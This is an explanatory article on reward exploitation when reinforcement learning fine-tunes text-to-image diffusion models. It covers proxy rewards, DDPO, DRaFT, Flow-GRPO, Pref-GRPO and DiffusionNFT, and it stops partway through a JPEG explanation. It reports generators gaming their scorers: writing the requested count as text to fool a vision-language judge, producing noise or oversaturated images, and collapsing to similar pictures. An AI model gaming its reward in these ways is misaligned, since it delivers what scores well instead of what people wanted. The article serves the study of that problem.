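# Reward exploitation in text-to-image reinforcement learning: file-size, aesthetic and prompt-alignment rewards in diffusion models

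## Text-to-image diffusion models, rewards and proxies

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many of these models, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images. They can then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures, a program scores each one, and updates to the network make high-scoring pictures more likely. The score, called the reward, may be the size of the compressed image file, a prediction of how beautiful people would find the picture, or an estimate of how well the picture matches the prompt. People usually want more than any of these scores captures, and training sometimes produces pictures that score very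 well but that nobody would choose. Researchers call this reward hacking, overoptimisation or reward exploitation.

### From noise to image

Diffusion became a serious way of making images when Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, obtained high-quality samples from it. The method has two halves, which the survey *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out plainly. A fixed forward process takes a training image and adds Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) over many steps, until the picture has gone. A learned reverse process undoes the damage. During training the network receives an image at some random stage of ruin, together with its caption, and predicts the noise in it. In the notation of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, training minimises

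$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z,c)-\epsilon\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the noisy image, $c$ the caption, $\epsilon$ the noise actually present and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess.

To make a new picture, a sampler draws pure noise, $x_T$, passes it through the network with the prompt to get a slightly cleaner image, $x_{T-1}$, and repeats until it reaches the finished picture, $x_0$. In most samplers, each step is a random draw from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose spread comes from a preset schedule. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion v1.4. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) kept the training procedure but changed the sampler so that the starting noise alone can determine the picture, and produced good samples 10 to 50 times faster.

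Flow matching also turns noise into an image, but along a simpler path. It joins a noise sample $x_0$ and a training image $x_1$ (the numbering now runs the other way) with a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$. The velocity along the line is constant, $x_1-x_0$, and the network learns to predict it from $x_t$ and $t$. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) gives the loss as the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity. Lines from many noise–image pairs pass near any given point, and the network learns their average velocity, so the generated path is not perfectly straight. It is still straighter than the usual diffusion path, and *StocBench* (2026) gives this as the reason why fewer steps suffice. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, treats the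 standard diffusion path as a special case of flow matching. One difference from diffusion is that the ordinary flow sampler draws no random numbers after the initial noise, which is awkward for reinforcement learning algorithms that need a probability for each step.

According to Black and colleagues, text-to-image diffusion models depend critically on one further device, classifier-free guidance, for pictures that look good. Ho and Salimans introduced it. During training they delete the condition (for an image generator, the prompt) at random some of the time, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step they then combine the two predictions:

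$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z).$$

With $w=0$ this is ordinary sampling under the prompt. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. (Conventions vary, so the guidance weight of 5 in the experiments of Black and colleagues corresponds to $w=4$ here.) *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that stronger guidance improves the match with the condition but reduces diversity. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows in a two-dimensional toy example how guidance removes outliers and crowds the samples towards the centre of the data. Guidance therefore makes a base model's samples less varied before any reward is applied.

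Ho and Salimans wanted guidance without a classifier, in part because the older method, classifier guidance, resembles an adversarial attack, a small change to an image that fools a classifier. Classifier guidance nudged each noisy image in the direction that made a separate image classifier more confident. The standard quality scores of the time also came from image classifiers, so a better score might show only that the sampler produced images that classifiers rated highly, a concern that also applies to rewards.

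### What pretraining leaves out and what a reward adds

Pretraining on captioned images teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its training set, including dull photographs and vague captions. The denoising loss approximates likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training images. Black and colleagues argue that likelihood is a poor guide to visual quality, and note that changes which make the training objective follow likelihood more strictly often make the pictures worse. Captions also omit many properties that people might care about. They rarely mention file size, for example, so users can't request a small file through the prompt. The base model also can't fulfill some requests. In Black and colleagues' experiments, "a dolphin riding a bike" had a success rate of zero before further training.

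A reward is a function $r(x_0,c)$ that takes a finished image and its prompt and returns a number. Reinforcement learning changes the network to raise the average reward over many prompts. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, contrast this with ordinary fine-tuning, where developers collect new example images but keep the old loss. Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself, so developers don't need examples of good images, and they can use any scoring program that returns a number. The risk is that training no longer directly constrains anything the score omits, whereas the older objective at least tied the model to real images.

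### The networks inside the scorers

Many rewards start from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained the pair on about 400 million captioned images from the internet, making each image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the same batch. As a result, the embedding of a turtle picture lies near that of the word "turtle". One can measure how well an image matches a prompt by the angle between their embeddings, or train a small scorer on the embeddings. The aesthetic predictor that Black and colleagues used is a linear model on CLIP embeddings, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Embeddings may lose details such as the exact number of turtles, because CLIP seldom needs them in training,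 where recognising the main subject is often enough to pick the right caption out of a batch of unrelated ones.

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. It usually feeds the output of an image encoder, often CLIP's, into a large language model, which learns to use that output through further training on images paired with descriptions, questions and answers. Black and colleagues used LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, to compute a reward. LLaVA described each generated image in a sentence, and a second program measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. Other designs ask the model a question ("does this image show six turtles?") and use the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. Such a scorer can handle requests whose details a CLIP embedding doesn't capture well, but it can also misread an image and reward it by mistake.

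### Proxy, target and exploitation

The *target* is the quality people want in an image, such as how well they judge it to match its prompt. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the target as $r^\star$ and the proxy as $\tilde r$, and call the proxy misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as $r^\star$. By this definition, the scale of the scores does not matter, so a proxy that gave every image half the score it deserved would not be misspecified.

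*Reward exploitation* is a rise in the proxy reward while the target stalls or falls. Some authors use the term only when the target falls. It doesn't imply that the model intends anything, since the updates just make high-scoring images more likely.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Researchers on image generators now picture this as a proxy reward that keeps rising while the target peaks and falls. That picture comes from language models, where *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the curve. Collecting human judgements throughout a training run is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside 10% for testing, and trained smaller proxy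 models on the rest. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Under both methods the proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then flattened and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two short formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from where it started. Then

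$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance, the gold score is back to that of the untrained model, although the proxy score is much higher. The second curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully at $n=60{,}000$, which is decent evidence that it is more than a convenient fit. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance.

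Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how far a model can safely move from its base model given the amount of comparison data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence from the base model that training allows. Moving further than about $\log M$ brings no extra gain and risks a loss, which gives some theoretical support to the common practice of penalizing KL divergence. Taken at face value, the law means that doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

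Both studies concern text, and both use a model in place of people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between the labels people give and what they intend. The early evidence for images is more limited. Black and colleagues trained on one learned scorer, ImageReward, and tracked the score from another, the aesthetic predictor. For one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. That drop resembles the gold curve, but the aesthetic score is itself a proxy, so its fall doesn't necessarily mean that people liked the pictures less.

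### Three ways for a score to go wrong

In an invented example, a model produces four pictures for the prompt "six turtles", and people rank them. Three programs also score the pictures. The first compares a vision-language model's description of each picture with the prompt, the second gives smaller files higher scores, and the third uses an object detector and gives 1 if it finds exactly six turtles and 0 otherwise.

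| Picture | People's rank | Description match | File size (smaller is better) | Six turtles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Six turtles on a pebble beach | 1 | 0.90 | 92 kB | 1 |
| B. Five turtles on plain sand | 2 | 0.70 | 41 kB | 0 |
| C. Six turtles, two with fused shells | 3 | 0.88 | 78 kB | 1 |
| D. Eight turtles under the words "six turtles" | 4 | 0.95 | 66 kB | 0 |

The description scorer measures roughly the right thing and makes an error. It puts D first, apparently because it took the lettering for a count, and Black and colleagues met a real case much like it. How much harm errors do depends on their kind. Gao and colleagues consider the mildest, where the proxy is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow a bell curve, then of any lead in proxy score only the fraction

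$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

is real on average. With as much noise as signal, that is half. Disappointing, but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so noise of this sort cannot produce a peak and a fall. For that they mainly blame errors that grow as training carries the model away from the examples on which the scorer learned. A reward model that has seen only cases where the longer answer was better will go on favouring length when answers have become far too long. Uehara and colleagues give the same warning for diffusion models with learned rewards: rated data cover a limited region, and outside it a high score may go with a low true reward.

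File size is different because the byte count is exact. It ranks B first and A last, and more data or a larger scorer would not change that order, since the score does not measure whether an image shows a turtle. Whether a run that shrinks the files counts as exploitation depends on what the developer wanted. The run succeeds if the developer cared only about storage, but if they wanted small files of recognisable turtles, the reward left out recognisability.

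The detector counts correctly, but the count is only part of what people look at. A and C get the same reward, although C contains a deformed animal. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe rewards for image generation as "inherently partial" in this sense, and Wang and colleagues explain that combining many qualities into one number gives quite different outputs the same score. The reward therefore does not push the model from C towards A, and if fused shells are easier to produce, training can drift towards C without lowering the reward.

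Ties of this kind are common. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as clean and the other as containing visible artefacts, such as distorted objects. Grounding DINO, a text-prompted object detector, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", it gave both images the maximum score, while HPS, a scorer trained on human choices between images, gave the flawed image a higher score than the clean one, 0.299 against 0.280.

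## How reinforcement learning trains a diffusion model

A reward affects the generator only through an update rule, which turns a batch of scores into changes to the network's weights. Making high-scoring pictures more probable is hard to do directly, because the probability that a diffusion model produces a given picture is an integral over all the chains of noisy images that could have ended in it, which nobody can compute exactly. Researchers have found several ways around this, and the choice among them affects how fast training exploits a flawed scorer and how strongly it reacts to small scoring errors.

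### Reward-weighted regression

The method closest to ordinary training keeps the denoising loss and changes the data. The model generates pictures, a program scores them, and the model then trains on its own pictures, with high-scoring ones counting for more. Black and colleagues tried two weightings. One is exponential,

$$w(x_0,c)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\big(r(x_0,c)/\alpha\big),$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ makes the weight rise more sharply with the reward and $Z$ is a normalising constant. The other gives a picture weight 1 if it passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. In their runs the threshold threw away the lowest-scoring 90% of the pictures for each prompt. A developer can stop after one round or repeat the cycle with fresh pictures.

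The exponential form has a reason behind it. Suppose a developer wants a high average reward but also wants to stay near the base model, and so looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$. Uehara and colleagues give the solution:

$$q^\star(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\alpha\big).$$

The distribution $q^\star$ multiplies the base model's probability for each picture by a factor that depends only on the score. With $\alpha=0.1$, if one picture scores 0.2 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$, whether the extra 0.2 came from better drawing or from a scorer's mistake. Training a model to maximise the likelihood of the base model's pictures, with each picture weighted by its factor, would produce $q^\star$, given enough pictures and a large enough network.

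However, the denoising loss only approximates likelihood through a bound, and the argument for the reward weights doesn't hold for a bound. Black and colleagues conclude that reward-weighted regression has no real theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimises the reward only very approximately. They attribute this to the method's use of finished pictures without the steps that produced them.

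### Denoising as a series of decisions

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) treats each denoising step as a decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c,t,x_t)$. The action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, and the policy is the sampler's distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$. The reward is zero until the final step, when it equals $r(x_0,c)$ for the finished image $x_0$.

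Because each step is a Gaussian draw, with mean $\mu_\theta$ and spread $\sigma_t$, the awkward probability becomes easy to compute:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}.$$

The training program has recorded the images before and after each denoising step, and it has the mean and spread of the model's distribution for the later image, so it can calculate the step's log-probability. The log-probability of a whole chain is the sum of these terms over its steps, plus a term for the initial noise that doesn't depend on the model's weights. The program doesn't need to consider other chains that might have led to the same picture.

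To raise the average reward, DDPO needs its gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$. The average is an integral of reward times probability over chains, and since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big].$$

This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. For a Gaussian step, the gradient of the log-probability moves the mean towards the image that the sampler drew. A large positive reward therefore makes similar draws more likely at every step of the chain, and a negative reward makes them less likely. The formula does not include the scorer's derivative, so even a byte count can serve as the reward.

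The formula holds only for pictures that the current weights produced, which would allow a single update before sampling again. Black and colleagues also tested a version that reuses pictures. It multiplies each step's term by the ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

which corrects for the fact that older weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ drew the sample. With this importance-sampling estimator, they split each batch of 256 pictures into four parts and made four updates. The correction becomes inaccurate once the new policy is far from the old one, so they borrowed clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Once $\rho_t$ has moved past a set limit in the direction that the reward favours, the step stops contributing to the update. They set the limits at $1\pm10^{-4}$, a much narrower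 range than in most reinforcement learning. A change of one part in ten thousand in a step's probability is enough to switch it off until the next batch.

The estimator multiplies each picture's update by its reward, so if every picture scores between 5 and 7, it reinforces bad pictures along with good ones. DDPO therefore keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt, subtracts the mean and divides by the deviation. Subtracting the mean leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the estimate much less noisy. Because the mean is kept per prompt, a picture of a whale is compared only with other pictures of whales. Black and colleagues also had to include classifier-free guidance in the training loop. When they trained only the prompt-conditioned prediction and applied guidance only while sampling, results got worse quickly after the first round. They suspect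 that each update left the guidance weight badly calibrated.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression on three rewards (small files, large files and predicted aesthetic quality), counting how many images each method had to score. DDPO reached higher rewards on all three. Its importance-sampling version did slightly better than the plain one, while the two regression weightings performed about equally. The comparison could have been unfair, since DDPO generated new images after every 256 and regression only after every 10,000. When the researchers made regression sample more often, its results improved up to a point and then got worse, and it never matched DDPO.

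*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports, from correspondence with the DDPO researchers, that the aesthetic reward in the original runs contained a bug. The rerun reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored pictures. The bug doesn't affect the file-size results, and later work on another model, described below, also found that regression performed weakly. But all these curves show the proxy reward, and a method that raises it faster may also exploit its flaws sooner.

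### Backpropagating through the scorer

DDPO learns one number from each picture. When the scorer is a neural network, a developer can get far more out of it, because the same calculus that trains networks also tells how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Clark and colleagues built a method on this, direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT). It writes the finished picture as a function of the weights, the prompt and the initial noise, and maximises

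$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),c)\big]$$

by following the chain rule from the score to the pixels and back through the denoising steps to the weights. Fifty steps would need a great deal of memory. DRaFT saves some by training only small matrices added to the frozen network (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them.

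Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, a scorer fitted to human choices between images. Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps raised the score from the base model's 0.270 to 0.303, while backpropagating through only the last step raised it to 0.347. Gradients grew explosively along the longer chains. A variant that adds fresh noise to the finished picture and averages the last-step gradient over two such copies reached 0.354. Training through only the last step still changes the whole chain, because the same network performs every step. When they applied the trained matrices only during the last few steps of sampling, the pictures hardly changed. The difference became substantial when the matrices were applied for 10 to 20 steps.

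An earlier method, reward feedback learning (ReFL), stops at a random step near the end of the chain, predicts the clean picture in one step, and scores that prediction. It reached 0.343 on HPSv2 in the comparison by Clark and colleagues. AlignProp, which Prabhudesai and colleagues published in the same year as DRaFT, also backpropagates the reward into the generator.

On the aesthetic reward, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. However, DRaFT needs a reward with a gradient, and a byte count doesn't have one. Clark and colleagues therefore used a proxy for file size. They rewrote JPEG compression in differentiable form and rewarded images that lost little when compressed and restored.

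Access to the scorer's gradient plausibly makes exploitation easier, since adversarial attacks on image classifiers use the classifier's gradient. In an experiment close to such an attack, Clark and colleagues prompted a generator for a mouse and rewarded it when a standard classifier labelled the picture a cat. The trained model kept the mouse's shape and gave it cat-like textures. Their runs with an aesthetic reward failed in a more familiar way, with pictures that improved at first but later became very similar to one another. Randomly switching off 95% of the scorer's units during training (dropout) did not prevent this.

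A model can exploit a reward without using the reward's gradient. DDPO does not use that gradient, yet it ended up producing noise when rewarded for large files, and it learned to write the requested number into the picture when a vision-language model was the judge. The evidence above also does not show that using the gradient makes exploitation worse at a given score. A fair test would stop a gradient-based run and a DDPO run at the same proxy reward and ask people which pictures they preferred. Clark and colleagues instead compared the methods by the number of pictures scored, so their result concerns speed.

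They also report a transfer test that is mild evidence against this worry. A model trained on PickScore, another scorer fitted to human choices, by passing gradients through the last sampling step raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.288. This is about a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself, so at least part of what the model learned was not specific to one scorer. However, the two scorers start from the same CLIP network and may share its weaknesses. On present evidence, gradient access lets a developer reach exploited images sooner, but it is not known whether it also makes those images worse at equal reward.

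### Making a deterministic sampler random

Newer image generators mostly use flow matching. DDPO cannot train them with their ordinary sampler, which makes no random draws after the initial noise. Each step therefore has only one possible outcome, so DDPO has no alternatives to favour. Training also has little to explore, because all the variety comes from the starting noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved the problem by adding randomness to the sampler without changing the distribution of images it produces.

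They number the straight line the other way round, so that $x_0$ is the picture, $x_1$ the noise and $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$. The velocity $v=x_1-x_0$ therefore points from picture to noise, and sampling runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$. The ordinary sampler follows $dx_t=v_\theta\,dt$. Flow-GRPO replaces it with

$$dx_t=\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw,$$

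where $dw$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ controls how much of it enters. The extra term looks arbitrary until one substitutes the straight line for $x_t$, which turns $x_t+(1-t)v$ into $x_1$, the noise. The bracket thus contains the network's estimate of the noise in the current image. Because time runs backwards, the term removes a little of that estimated noise while $\sigma_t\,dw$ adds fresh noise. Liu and colleagues prove that the two balance, in the sense that at every $t$ the new sampler produces the same distribution of noisy images as the old one. In practice the program takes finite steps, each of which is a draw from a Gaussian, and the machinery of DDPO applies again.

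Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and varied $a$. With $a=0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Raising $a$ helped until about $0.7$, the value they adopted. Much larger values degraded the images so badly that the reward fell to zero and training failed.

The update rule comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first developed for language models. PPO usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one. For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates a group of $G=24$ pictures and gives picture $i$ the group advantage

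$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every denoising step that led to picture $i$ gets the same advantage. This advantage replaces the reward in a clipped objective like DDPO's, and Liu and colleagues add a KL penalty to the objective.

Generating the groups of pictures is the slowest part of training. Flow-GRPO trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which normally takes 40 steps per picture, but uses only 10 steps during training and returns to 40 for the finished model. The 10-step pictures have shifted colours, blurred detail and other visible flaws. These flaws do limited harm because they affect all the pictures in a group similarly, and the advantage depends only on differences within the group. Training ran more than four times faster with no loss in final reward. Going down to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain. The scorer therefore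 rates rougher pictures than users will see, but the good final rewards suggest that its comparisons mostly hold for 40-step pictures too.

Liu and colleagues also tried other update rules with the same group size: fine-tuning on the best picture of each group, reward-weighted regression, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the best picture against the worst. Flow-GRPO beat all of them on a human-preference scorer and on a test of object counts, colours and positions, where it raised accuracy from 63% to 95%. Reward-weighted regression did not improve over time, which agrees with an earlier result from Black and colleagues on a different kind of model.

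The approach spread quickly. The survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, counts more than 200 papers that build on it. Many of them try to fix the way it treats all denoising steps equally. Early steps settle a picture's layout and late ones its detail, yet every step gets the same advantage, even when the layout is good and a hand is botched. DenseGRPO, a method from the survey, has the network predict the finished picture at each step, scores the predictions, and credits each step with the change in score. TreeGRPO lets several chains branch from the same half-finished image, so differences among their final scores must come from what happened after the branch. Finer credit makes training more efficient, but it can't correct the scorer, so a step that adds an exploitable artefact is still rewarded, and more precisely than before.

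### Small errors and the group advantage

If a group contains four pictures with rewards 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. The first three pictures each get an advantage of about $-0.58$, and the last gets about $+1.73$. If the last reward were 0.21 instead of 0.8, the mean would be 0.2025 and the standard deviation about 0.0043, but the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size.

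In the first group, the last picture is probably much better than the others. In the second, the 0.01 might come from a slight colour cast that happens to raise the score. Without the division, the second group would have one sixtieth of the first group's influence on the update.

Scoring errors have more influence as training succeeds. For example, a scorer might make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Early on, the pictures in a group differ in true quality by about 0.1, and the errors account for only 1% of the variance in the scores. Later, the model produces uniformly good pictures that differ by 0.005, and the errors account for 80%. The advantages are as large as before, but they now mostly reflect errors. Random errors would largely cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias would push every group in the same direction. If the scorer always adds a little for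 saturated colour, saturation becomes the main reason one good picture scores higher than another.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward exploitation in GRPO. They note that a group's gradient contains the factor $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In their experiments, training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated pictures, and training on UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a vision-language model, produced unnaturally dark ones while the score kept rising.

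The diagnosis is right about the arithmetic but is probably overstated. The normalisation factor is the same for every picture in a group, so it changes how much the group counts against other groups, but not which pictures the update favours. The preference for dark pictures must already be in the scorer. Normalisation gives a small preference more weight than it should have, but removing normalisation would still leave the scorer biased.

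Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A preference model looks at two pictures from the group at a time and picks the better one, and each picture's reward is its win rate,

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}\big(x_0^i\succ x_0^j\big),$$

the share of the other pictures that it beats. Wang and colleagues argue that it is easier to tell which of two similar pictures is better than to give each an accurate score, and that win rates spread out between 0 and 1 instead of bunching together. They report a gain of 5.84 percentage points on UniGenBench and less exploitation. They built UniGenBench themselves, and a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does the marking, so people's judgement enters only indirectly.

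Comparisons may not remove the amplification, because Pref-GRPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, now that of the win rates. If four pictures have a strict order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are about $+1.34$, $+0.45$, $-0.45$ and $-1.34$, whether the best picture is much better than the others or only slightly better. Any benefit therefore has to come from more reliable judgements of close pairs. A preference model that always picked the more saturated picture would give the most saturated one in the group a perfect win rate. The comparisons also require more computation, since a group of 24 pictures contains 276 pairs.

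### DiffusionNFT

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced diffusion negative-aware fine-tuning, the algorithm behind some of the strongest recent results. It returns to reward-weighted regression, a weighted version of the pretraining loss, and adds negative examples. Zheng, Chen and colleagues objected that Flow-GRPO needs a special random sampler, must store every intermediate image and is cumbersome to combine with classifier-free guidance. Their method needs only the finished images and their scores, and works with any sampler.

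It begins by converting each raw reward into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left[\frac{r^{\text{raw}}-\mathrm{mean}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right],$$

where the mean is that of pictures for the same prompt and $Z$ is a scale. It then adds fresh noise to each picture, as in pretraining, and computes the true velocity $v$ of the noisy image. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the prediction of the network that generated the pictures and $v_\theta$ that of the network in training. DiffusionNFT forms two mixtures,

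$$v^+=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta,$$

and minimises

$$\mathcal L=r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2.$$

The second mixture, $v^-$, contains the opposite of whatever change the new network makes to the old prediction. Training fits $v^+$ to good pictures and $v^-$ to bad ones. Because the change in $v^-$ is reversed, fitting it to a bad picture pushes the network away from that picture.

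Multiplying out the squares makes this plainer. Write $\delta=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$ for the change in the network's prediction and $e=v-v_{\text{old}}$ for the old network's error on the picture. Then

$$\mathcal L=\beta^2\|\delta\|^2-2\beta\,(2r-1)\,\delta\cdot e+\|e\|^2.$$

The first term discourages any change from the old network, and the last doesn't depend on the new one, so the network learns from the reward through the middle term. That term's weight, $2r-1$, is positive for pictures above the prompt's average, negative for those below, and zero for an average one. Reward-weighted regression never gives a negative weight. Zheng and colleagues found that training without the negative side led to collapse.

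The scale $Z$ affects how strongly small reward differences influence training. Zheng and colleagues allow it to be the standard deviation of the reward across all prompts. If that deviation is 0.25, the winning picture in the first of the two earlier groups of four gets the full weight of 1 after clipping, and the others get $-0.6$. In the second group, where the gap is 0.01, the winner gets 0.03 and the others get $-0.01$. This removes the amplification of small differences more directly than pairwise comparison does, but it also leaves any bias in the scorer in place.

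Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT is 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO across four tasks. On GenEval, an object-detection test, DiffusionNFT raised the model's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because the base model was run without guidance, which the model no longer needs after training.

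Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to much larger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. In blind votes on Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' pictures, the trained FLUX.2-dev rated 69 points above its base model. They had trained it on a carefully built combination of rewards. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference model alone, the reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell, so the newer algorithm does not protect against a weak reward.

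DiffusionNFT generates its training pictures with a slowly updated average of past versions of the network being trained. *DiffusionART* (2026) reports that the method becomes unstable unless developers carefully tune how fast that average updates. It attributes the instability to a hidden force in the loss that the positive and negative terms only partly cancel. Its replacement method first combines all the rewards for a prompt into one direction of improvement, which removes the force, and then limits drift with a second update. On a video model with 13 billion parameters, the new method matched DiffusionNFT's late-stage rewards in about a twelfth of the computing time and went on to reach mean rewards 28.8% higher. These rewards come from the scorers used for training, so they don't establish that people would prefer the videos.

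## Rewards based on file size

When training with a learned scorer produces bad images, it is often unclear whether the scores were wrong or whether they accurately measured a property that isn't enough to make an image good. A file-size reward rules out the first explanation because file size can be measured exactly.

Black and colleagues chose file size as a reward for practical reasons. Captions and prompts give no control over it, but any computer can measure it exactly and almost instantly. This makes it a convenient test of whether reinforcement learning can achieve something that the usual methods cannot.

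Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision. Each prompt named one of the 398 animal categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Every picture measured 512 by 512 pixels, so its file size depended only on how well its content compressed. In the "compressibility" task, the reward is the negative of the JPEG file size in kilobytes, so training makes files smaller. The "incompressibility" task uses the file size itself as the reward. Black and colleagues have released the weights of both trained models.

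### How JPEG turns a picture into bytes

JPEG saves space by storing fine detail coarsely or not at all. The JPEG standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), describes the process for one component of a picture at a time. A colour picture usually has one component for brightness (luminance) and two for colour (chrominance).

The encoder first cuts the component into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which converts a block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave-like pattern. One coefficient, the DC coefficient, is proportional to the block's average brightness. The other 63, the AC coefficients, measure patterns that vary across the block, from gradual shading to a fine checkerboard. These steps lose almost no information, because the pixels can be recovered from the coefficients.

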